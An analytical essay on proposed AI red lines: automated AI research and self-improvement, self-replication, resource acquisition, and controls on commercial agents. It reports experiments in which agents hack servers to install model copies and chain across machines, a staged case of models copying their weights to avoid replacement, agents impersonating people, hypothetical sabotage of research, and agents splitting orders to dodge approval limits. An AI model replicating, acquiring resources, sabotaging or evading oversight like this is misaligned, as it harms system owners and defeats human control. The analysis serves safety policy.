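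Drexler also distinguished participating in research from guiding and monitoring it, which he argued people could do from outside the main loop without slowing it. If so, a company would lose very little by keeping people in charge. Anthropic's experience supports him on guidance, since one engineer can direct a lot of work. It doesn't support him on monitoring, because checking what thousands of agents have built takes a person far more time than deciding what to build. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes too.

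### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on how far automation has gone comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Neither figure measures who decides what the code should do, and Claude's share could reach 100% at a laboratory where people still chose every experiment.

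Anthropic's other tests come closer to research. In one, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. However, people set the goal and the scoring in advance, and the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the program was originally.

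Anthropic also tested its models' judgement. It took 129 moments from real work sessions at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked the models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

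In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that applies Epoch AI's scale to its own research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" (level 4) on 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the problems the company acknowledges include using AI to judge AI-made work and the lack of a standard method.

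The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could also have come from a modest improvement, if much of the work was already just short of level 4 in February. Anthropic could show the change more clearly by publishing the share at every level each time.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company set both goals and assessed for itself whether it had met the first. The term "automated AI researcher" also leaves open whether people would still choose the research questions in 2028.

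### What outsiders found

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected to the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic later polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview roughly quadrupled their output. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it.

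Even if the fourfold gain for staff is accurate, it wouldn't make research four times as fast. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* explains that speeding up the labour in AI research fivefold doesn't necessarily speed up the research fivefold, since research needs more than labour. For example, an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week still takes a week, however quickly the staff work.

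Outsiders have sometimes found less than companies claimed, but METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI supported what the company had told its investors. Such checks are rare. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. This would be a useful check on surveys because spending figures don't depend on how productive engineers feel.

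### When a loop feeds itself

Suppose AI systems supply all the effort in AI research. Let *r* be the number of times AI ability doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, because the easier discoveries have gone. But the AI supplying that effort is now twice as able, which in this model means it does research twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is therefore

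$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

If *r* is 1.25, the next doubling needs 1.74 times the effort and takes 0.87 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times the effort and takes 1.19 times as long. The difference soon becomes very large. If the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
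| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 29 months | 148 months |

Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. With an *r* of 0.8, progress might jump when AI replaced the human researchers, but it would then slow with every doubling.

The value of *r* also can't stay above 1 forever. If it stayed at 1.25, the scenario in the table's first row would reach infinitely many doublings in just under four years, which is impossible. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* points out that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, which flattens as the system nears some physical limit. The formula can't be used to predict how high the curve rises before it flattens.

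Today people supply much of the effort, so the loop is weaker than *r* alone implies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, take this into account with a condition that amounts to

$$r \times a \times c > 1$$

Here *r* counts doublings of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a model needs less computing to reach a given ability. The term *a* is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI ability, and *c* is the percentage rise in ability from a 1% rise in efficiency. In the simple loop above, *a* and *c* are both 1. If AI contributed half as strongly, so that *a* was 0.5, and *r* was 1.25, the product of the three terms would be 0.625 and the loop would not sustain itself. If the product were above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if the laboratory added no people or chips.

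Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, roughly three-fifths of that threshold. They say the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

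The 9% figure is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, a kind of evidence METR distrusts. If engineers overstate the help, the loop is weaker than the estimate implies. The laboratories also don't publish how much computing power they use to run AI researchers, so the economists had no data for one of their inputs. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is a reason to doubt that the loop already sustains itself, but it doesn't help much in predicting when it might.

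Several things could also stop a loop that had started. Experiments need chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experimental work and 10% to final training runs. AI may also help most with improvements that are easy to check and have limited room for gains. For example, a program running at half its maximum possible efficiency can only double in speed. Research could then speed up only until the remaining problems were ones AI couldn't help with.

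The speed of progress doesn't show whether a laboratory has crossed the threshold into recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for the spread of disease. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number depends on how a laboratory organises its research, and it need not pass 1 at any particular level of AI ability. A laboratory could cross the threshold before progress visibly speeds up, or progress very quickly without crossing it, for example by buying far more chips.

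### Has the line already been crossed?

Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said in 2025 that GPT-5 "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", because the previous model had helped to generate GPT-5's training data. By then, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve had improved the training of the models it runs on.

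If any feedback counts as recursive self-improvement, Amodei is right. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that this definition could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and nobody proposes banning that.

The usual reply is that people still decide what to work on. Anthropic agrees that Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals, but argues that these may matter less than they seem. Great insights such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If people did only the few percent of work that sets the direction and Claude did the rest, each person would steer far more research than before.

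Both sides have a point, because human direction addresses concerns about control but not about pace. A laboratory whose staff chose every research question could still move too fast for regulators or its own safety team. Human direction also gives control only if people know how the agents carry it out. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer.

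No company has reported building a model without people, and on this evidence the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain itself. People still choose most of the questions and approve the results, but they see only a tiny part of the work in between. A laboratory could reach level 5 without anyone deciding to, if its staff gradually stopped reading the reports they approved.

### Whether AI systems would want to improve themselves

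Omohundro argues that almost any capable, goal-seeking system would pursue self-improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses similar premises to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He reasons that a more capable successor might have different goals and would be better at achieving them. A system that protects its own goals would then have the same reason to avoid building a successor as people have to be wary of building superintelligence.

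Training a successor on the same goal wouldn't solve the problem, because a trained model can end up with a goal that only resembles the intended one. In Salib's example, a system trained to make paper clips comes to value bending metal. Its successor gets the same rewards, discovers that casting is quicker, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first system would see it as a failure and a rival for the metal.

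Whether a system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor to its own goals. A system that recognised the danger first would stop until it could align a successor, while one that had already learned to align successors would have no reason to stop. Salib expects recognition to come first, since most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. He thinks alignment is the hardest of the three, so he predicts that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems.

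Salib's argument is a good objection to the assumption that a capable system would improve itself as soon as it could. It has little bearing on current laboratories, where AI systems improve AI because people assign them the work. Salib allows for this in a footnote that excludes tool-like systems humans use to improve AI and calls them "a serious danger". The argument also assumes a system with lasting goals that it acts to protect. An agent whose only goal is to finish its assignment would have no reason to refuse.

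A refusal would not be entirely comforting either. Salib suggests that systems that refused might sabotage human research by corrupting data and adding bugs to code. He says this could save people from building superintelligence, but a laboratory whose agents secretly sabotaged its work would already have lost control of them.

Microsoft's draft Code looks odd because it covers spontaneous self-improvement, which Salib thinks is unlikely, but omits assigned self-improvement, which is already well under way at other laboratories.

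### Wordings that could serve as a rule

Earlier, a Microsoft engineer told each model to rewrite the training program for the next. That example separates the wordings fairly well.

| Wording | Would it stop the engineer? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI may not contribute to improving AI | Yes | Every leading laboratory already breaks it |
| No system able to improve itself | Unclear | Could cover good coding models, yet miss Drexler's many services |
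| No self-sustaining acceleration | Only if the loop was strong enough | Nobody can yet measure this reliably |
| No successor built without human involvement | No | One approval a month would satisfy it |
| No successor built without human approval and assistance | Probably, after a few rounds | Does not say how much assistance is enough |

Self-sustaining acceleration is worth estimating, and a high estimate would be a good reason to slow down. A ban on it would work poorly, because a company could honestly believe it was complying and be wrong. Amodei's objection to development with no human involved is much clearer, but it applies only once development is fully automated, and a company could avoid it by keeping one person in a token role.

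The IDAIS wording is the best of these, and a company could repair its main weakness by naming the tasks that people must do. Chan and colleagues raise the option of requiring a minimum level of human involvement. Such a rule might bar AI from going beyond level 3 on Epoch AI's scale in choosing research goals, deciding what training rewards, or judging whether test results are good enough. It might also bar any frontier model from starting training, or starting work on its successor, until a named person has approved the step and written down what changed since the last model and why it should be safe. Because the rule would attach to tasks and events, it would apply equally to one self-editing program and to thousands of cooperating services.

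Two auditors could agree on whether someone had signed and given reasons, but they would find it harder to agree on whether that person understood the work. They would need to see the research logs to judge that. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would help by giving the person time to understand the work.

The rule would still allow research to go very fast. If the reserved tasks made up 5% of the work and each had to finish before the next step began, AI could speed up research as much as 20 times. At 20%, the limit would be five times. A company that worries about pace as well as control would therefore need to add a capability threshold to the prohibition, or reserve much more of the work for people than it would probably like.

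## What counts as self-replication or acquiring resources, and can current models do it?

Copying and gathering money leave traces that goals and self-improvement don't, since a copied model takes up space on a computer and money sits in an account. Rules against them should therefore be easier to write, as long as they distinguish forbidden copies from the many that engineers make every day.

### The parts of self-replication

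To replicate itself, an AI system has to do four things without human help:

- obtain the model's weights
- obtain computers that can run them
- start the copy, which means installing the software that runs the weights and the harness (the program that gives the model its instructions and tools)
- keep the copy running, although the computers' owner may notice it and someone has to pay for the electricity

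For many agents, the first step in self-replication, obtaining their own weights, is the hardest. An agent built on a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, sends its requests to the developer's servers and never has the weights. If it copied its harness to another machine, the copy would send requests to the same servers, and the developer could cut both off at once. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download another copy of the weights.

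A system that copied itself using stolen computers and other people's software would still count as self-replicating, because self-replication doesn't require building everything from scratch. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that no known organism does that, and that viruses rely on a host's entire machinery.

Hintze also tested ways for a model to reproduce without copying its weights. In one test, nine leading models had to write a program that trains a tiny language model to write out the same program. Five succeeded, and the tiny models' offspring also reproduced, but these tiny models could do nothing else. In another test, a successor trained on a small pre-trained model's output acquired only part of that model's knowledge. For a capable model, copying the weights is the only practical way to reproduce for now.

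### Copies that engineers make every day

| Practice | Does a new copy of the weights start running? | Who decided? | Self-replication? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent starts sub-agents to share its work | Usually not, since they use the same servers | The agent, within its operator's limits | No |
| A cloud service adds copies at busy times | Yes | The operator, who set the rule and the maximum | No |
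| A nightly backup saves the weights | No | The operator | No |
| An agent installs its model on a server that its owner rented for it | Yes | The owner | No |
| An agent installs its model on a machine that nobody assigned to it | Yes | The agent | Yes |

The last two rows could look identical in a log of technical steps. They differ in permission, so applying a rule on copying requires a record of which machines people have assigned to the agent. Location doesn't settle the matter, because a copy on the developer's own chips can also be unapproved.

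Some experimental results are hard to interpret for this reason. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. Operators also use such clusters to add copies under pressure, so the result is alarming only if the models exceeded their permissions.

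### What the tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering all four parts of self-replication. The tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computers, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

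The tasks were simplified and AISI scored them separately, so these figures don't mean that a model had a 60% chance of replicating. A model with an independent 60% chance at each of the four parts would complete all four only 13% of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already made a much bolder claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reporting that systems built on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), they reported the same of 11 out of 32 systems. The main criticism, noted by Air and colleagues, is that the agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, so the experiments tested little more than copying files and starting a program. The first paper's warning that AI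 systems might "form an AI species" goes far beyond what they tested. Still, the Fudan group showed early that fairly weak models could do this part, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind had concluded that their own models posed minimal risk.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the step that Fudan had left out by telling agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences.

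| Model | Released | Runs in which it refused | Success rate in the other runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 19% | 33% |

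Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so AISI's finding that models struggled with the later steps was soon out of date, at least for easy targets. But the Claude and GPT models don't have access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, and only the Qwen models copied themselves. Refusals offer little protection against the Qwen models because, as AISI points out, anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its training to refuse.

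Air and colleagues also gave one Qwen3.6-27B agent a single instruction and left it alone. It spread to three more machines, with each copy attacking the next machine, until the researchers stopped the experiment after 2 hours and 41 minutes. They had set up the targets in advance, so the experiment shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. In a separate test in which each copy had to launch the next attack by itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (about 6%).

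A population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one successor, on average, before someone removes it. At a 6% success rate, that takes at least 17 attempts. Each step in the chain of machines took about 54 minutes, so if every attempt took that long, a copy would have to survive for more than 15 hours. At 81%, two attempts would be enough. Real servers are mostly harder to break into, and their owners try to remove intruders, so how long a copy survives matters as much as how well it breaks in.

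### Small models on cheap devices

A copy could survive on household devices such as televisions, because few people check what these are running. Anthropic's researchers estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) that small models might be months away from spreading across such devices. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters (individual weights) could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

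GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, did better. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it spread a model to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the fifth. But it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, because GLM-5.2 couldn't fit on the devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had also removed some security steps.

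No model in the experiment was both capable enough to manage the whole process and small enough to run on its targets. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and small replicators to become possible soon afterwards. These replicators would probably be slow. Fifteen TV boxes working together, which cost about $55 each, ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 400-token message takes about 17 minutes.

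### What remains undemonstrated

None of these experiments shows a closed model stealing its own weights from its developer, or a copy surviving for long against people trying to remove it. No copy covered its own costs. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists the cost of servers and identity checks by the companies that rent them out among the remaining obstacles. This is a little surprising, because models did best at obtaining money and computers in AISI's tests, but those tests simplified the real checks.

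The evidence that models would replicate without instructions is also thin. AISI's report on models released up to October 2025 found no spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developer would replace them, but researchers had staged the situation. In October 2026, after the summer's attacks, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

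The size of large models gives defenders an advantage for now. Hintze expects that people would easily detect a current large model that tried to spread covertly. GLM-5.2's weights take up more than a terabyte and would take about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second.

That advantage is much smaller inside an AI company, where enormous files move between machines all day and the software for running models is already in place. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely there. According to Wiblin, a METR study involving Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta found that AI models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small "rogue deployments" inside the companies. If that is right, a company that wants to prevent self-replication should first check its own data centres.

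Companies have given replication less weight in their frameworks. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also used to track it. This may be reasonable, since copying does little harm unless the copies do something dangerous. But the change came while models' measured ability to replicate was rising quickly.

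### Four kinds of resource acquisition

Resource acquisition means an AI system gaining money, accounts, computing power or property beyond what people have given it. Some forms of it are much more worrying than others.

**Spending a budget** is not acquisition, because someone provided the money. It is also becoming routine. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use financial tools, and found that new ones increasingly allowed them to transfer assets and make trades. An agent could still use its budget to get something more lasting, such as a prepaid server that keeps running after its task ends.

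**Opening accounts** is ordinary office work if the owner asked for it and the accounts are in the owner's name, but agents have also done it without permission. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, according to its *Incident Report*. Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* reports that an Anthropic model under test at AISI set up accounts impersonating real people to persuade a human to approve what it was doing. The accounts cost nothing, but nobody had authorised the model to use these false identities.

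Agents have taken computing power too. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran code on dozens of its servers.

**Earning money** can be an agent's entire purpose. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run an automated shop in its office for about a month. The income belonged to Anthropic, and Claude could use it only as long as Anthropic allowed.

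Suleyman objected more directly to AI systems holding property in their own name than to other kinds of resource acquisition, criticising proposals to let them own assets and trade.

Suleyman's objection probably doesn't cover an agent that earns money for somebody else, since his 2023 test of AI progress was whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) summarises his worry as AI "given its own objectives and resources". "Own" could refer to legal title or to control, and control matters more. A practical test is whether a named person can take the money back without the system's cooperation. An agent that earns $1 million and deposits it in its owner's bank account would pass. An agent with $100 in a cryptocurrency wallet would fail if nobody else had the key.

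### Can an AI system own anything?

AI systems can't own property under current law. Only people and entities that the law treats as persons, such as companies, can do so, and no major legal system treats AI systems this way. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting them personhood. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a patent application can't name an AI system as the inventor, and it rejected the applicant's argument that he was entitled to the patent because he owned the machine. What an AI system produces therefore doesn't always belong to the system's owner, and some of it may belong to nobody.

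A pledge not to let AI legally own things would forbid something already impossible. The harder cases are those in which a system controls assets without legal title to them. A court can order a person to hand over money, but the order has no effect on a program that holds the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

An AI system could also use a company as a front. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds the company to follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, and some states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. But an AI system with a cooperative human to sign the papers wouldn't need a company without members.

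Suleyman thinks ownership would make AI harder to control, but Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that giving AI systems rights to hold property and make contracts could make people safer. A system with no rights has little to lose by fighting the people who might switch it off, whereas one that can trade with them benefits from peace. This argument depends on people still being strong enough to enforce the bargain, or on the system always gaining more from trade than from taking. Suleyman's restriction makes more sense for the near future, because people could still cut off a system's money even if it didn't value trade. The restriction also keeps the developer responsible. According to Asianet Newsable, Suleyman compared AI companies with makers of defective cars. If an AI had its own assets, its developer might try to use them to pay for damage the AI caused.

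### What a strict wording would ban by accident

A rule on copying is the easiest of the four to state. Two auditors with a list of assigned machines could usually agree on whether a copy was running elsewhere, without judging the system's goals or its share of the research. Oddly, neither Suleyman's statements nor the reported clauses of Microsoft's draft Code include such a rule.

Of the published wordings, the IDAIS rule worked best for self-improvement, but it works badly for self-replication because it requires human assistance as well as approval. An AI agent that manages a website might start extra copies of its model when visitors arrive at midnight. Read strictly, the rule would ban this because no human assists the agent, even though the operator approved the arrangement and capped the number of copies.

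The Global Call's example, which covers systems "capable of" self-replication, would ban far more. Self-replication uses ordinary system administration skills, such as copying large files, installing software and starting servers, and customers want coding agents to have them. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, has already shown it can self-replicate on Palisade's easy test, so a ban can no longer prevent the first such system from being built.

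A rule that covered only a system copying "itself" would be too narrow, since Opus 4.6 installed Qwen and GLM-5.2 installed Llama. A better rule would forbid an AI system from starting a copy of any model on a machine unless a named person has assigned the machine for that purpose. It would allow standing approvals that set a maximum, so that it wouldn't block cloud services and sub-agents.

A strict ban on acquiring resources would also inadvertently stop a shop's agent from taking payments, and arguably a research agent from saving its results to a disk. Limiting the ban to resources beyond the agent's authorised scope solves this, but an agent could still ask its owner for a slightly larger budget every month, give a good reason each time, and control a great deal of money after a few years without breaking the rule. To prevent this, a company would need a fixed limit on what any one agent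 can control, and someone other than the agent's owner to decide when to raise it.

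## Can a company sell AI agents and keep these red lines?

A limit on what one agent may control is a setting in a product, so it holds only if the seller offers it and the customer leaves it on. Customers buy agents to save work, and each limit leaves them with more of it to do.

### What agents do unsupervised in late 2026

Microsoft sells agents to offices mainly through Copilot, its AI assistant. Employees can already hand a whole workflow to Copilot's Cowork feature. On 17 November, Spataro announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026) that Autopilot, a more independent feature, was starting to reach customers in Microsoft's Frontier programme. Nex Panamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* (2026) describes Autopilot as a long-running agent that handles recurring tasks and moves projects forward without a prompt at each step. Microsoft designed it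 to keep tasks going 24 hours a day, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha ‘mãos’ no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro* (2026).

Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents on Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing them. That count doesn't show how many work unsupervised, and many may only answer simple questions, such as those about a firm's holiday policy. But some do higher-stakes work. Nex Panamá reports that Microsoft and the bank BNY have completed the first US Treasury bond trade negotiated by AI agents.

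METR measures the time horizon of leading models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon doesn't show how long a customer can safely leave an agent alone, because the tasks are mostly software work that is easy to score and a 50% success rate is far too low for most jobs.

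Suleyman wants assistants that do more, but he also wants "real restrictions on autonomy". In December 2025 he admitted that Copilot's agent features didn't "always get it right", but called them magical when they worked, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Executive Vows To Halt AI Work If It Imperils Humanity*. While agents make frequent mistakes, a company loses little by restricting them, because customers want to check the work anyway. Once agents become reliable, checking seems like a waste of time, so the pressure to drop the restrictions will probably be greatest when the agents are most capable.

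### A purchasing agent with a budget

Suppose a company that runs 12 dental clinics gives an agent $50,000 a month to keep them supplied with gloves, masks and anaesthetic. The agent may choose suppliers, start helper agents to share the work, and rewrite its own instructions after mistakes.

| Feature | Sets its own goals? | Improves itself? | Copies itself? | Acquires resources? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
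| Spends $50,000 a month | No, if the task is written down | No | Only if it rents a machine for another copy | Only if it gains credits or contracts beyond the budget |
| Chooses suppliers | Only sub-goals, unless it starts a new line of business | No | No | Only if it controls the supplier accounts |
| Starts helper agents | Only if helpers take on tasks from one another | No | Only on machines nobody assigned | Only if each helper gets its own budget |
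| Rewrites its instructions | Only if it can edit its task | Yes, mildly | No | Only if it can edit its cap |

The budget is acceptable, but a cap that counts only payments is easy to get around. The agent could sign a one-year contract at $4,000 a month in January, another in February, and so on. In December it would pay $48,000, still under the cap, and the company would owe another $264,000 the following year. The cap should count a contract's full value when the agent signs it. Refunds and loyalty credits should go into the company's own accounts, and the finance manager should be able to freeze the agent's card.

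Choosing a supplier is an ordinary sub-goal. But if the agent notices a bulk discount and starts buying extra gloves to resell to other clinics, it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it, although this might make money for the company. The company can prevent this by limiting the written task to buying listed supplies for the 12 clinics until a set date, and by giving the agent an account that can't sell. A list of approved suppliers would help against fraud, but the company also wanted the agent to find new suppliers.

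Starting helper agents usually isn't self-replication, but helpers can weaken other limits. If every order above $2,000 needs approval, five helpers could avoid it by splitting a $9,000 purchase into orders of $1,800 each. The threshold should apply to the group's total weekly spending with each supplier. The company should also cap the number of helpers, give them no permissions that the first agent lacks, and end their access when the task ends.

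Letting an agent rewrite its own instructions comes closest to a red line. Say a clinic runs out of anaesthetic because a manager took two days to approve an order. The agent might add "check stock on Mondays" to its instructions, which is harmless. It might also add "split urgent orders so that they don't need approval", which avoids the delay by removing a limit on the agent. The company can allow the first change and prevent the second by letting the agent edit a file of working notes while only a person can change the task, the budget and the approval rules. Someone should also read the new notes each week and be able to restore the old ones.

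With these settings, the agent complies with any red line whose wording depends on permission. It might still violate a literal reading of what Suleyman told Semafor, since an agent that learns from its mistakes can improve itself a little, even if a person approves every note.

Microsoft already sells tools that go further than editable notes. Nex Panamá reports that Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, can now train models automatically on signals from their use. Managers can't check a new set of weights by reading it, as they could with a note. That matters little for a model that sorts invoices, but a general-purpose model that ran agents and retrained itself on their results would come much closer to the self-updating models that experts in London discussed banning. Customers could make this safer by testing each retrained version before using it, though that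 would slow them down somewhat.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

A model can spend money only by writing a request, such as "pay this supplier $1,800", for ordinary software to carry out. That software can check the request first.

Microsoft describes most of the necessary safeguards in its transparency report. Each agent can have a verifiable identity, so the software can identify which agent is making a request. While an agent runs, policies define which tools and data it may use and under what conditions, and can hold a sensitive or irreversible action until a person approves it. Administrators can block an agent or revoke its access. The system also records what agents do and when it enforces a policy, so that a person can step in. Windows can now also run agents in containers that limit what they can access on a computer.

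In the dental company, an $1,800 order for gloves from an approved supplier would go through immediately, a one-year contract would wait for the finance manager, and a request to sell gloves would fail. The agent couldn't change these rules by rewriting its instructions, because the policy is stored elsewhere. This is containment in Suleyman's sense, and it is the best reason to think that a company can sell agents and keep its red lines.

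The duty to stop when a rule blocks the task is harder to enforce this way. If the policy blocks an order, the agent may look for another way to get the gloves, and the people who wrote the policy can't foresee every workaround. Stopping therefore depends mostly on training, which is why the draft Code treats a task completed by breaking a rule as a failure. As a backup, software can suspend an agent after, for instance, three blocked requests in a row. Customers can also test agents beforehand. Microsoft has released a tool called ASSERT that turns written policies for agents into repeatable tests, and the dental company could use it to check whether its agent splits orders before it gives the agent a card.

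All of this relies on customers choosing careful settings. If one in a thousand of the agents on Agent 365 had careless settings, that would be 50,000 agents. Microsoft could reduce that number by making the strict settings the default. To turn a red line into a real limit on its products, it would have to make a few of those settings compulsory, such as a total budget and an end date.

### What the controls cost

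Approval is the most expensive control because it uses people's time. If the purchasing agent places 300 orders a month and a manager needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 15 hours. If the 20 largest orders account for $29,000 of the $50,000, checking only those takes one hour and covers 58% of the money. But small orders can also be dangerous, since renting a server for another copy of an agent might cost a few dollars. The manager should therefore also check any kind of action that the agent hasn't taken before.

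People who get too many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of studies of prescribing software, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Neither figure shows how many people decided without reading, and many of those decisions were probably right. But someone who approves nearly everything is likely to miss the one request that matters, and the log will still record a human approval. A company could measure this by inserting a few bad orders and counting how many its managers approve.

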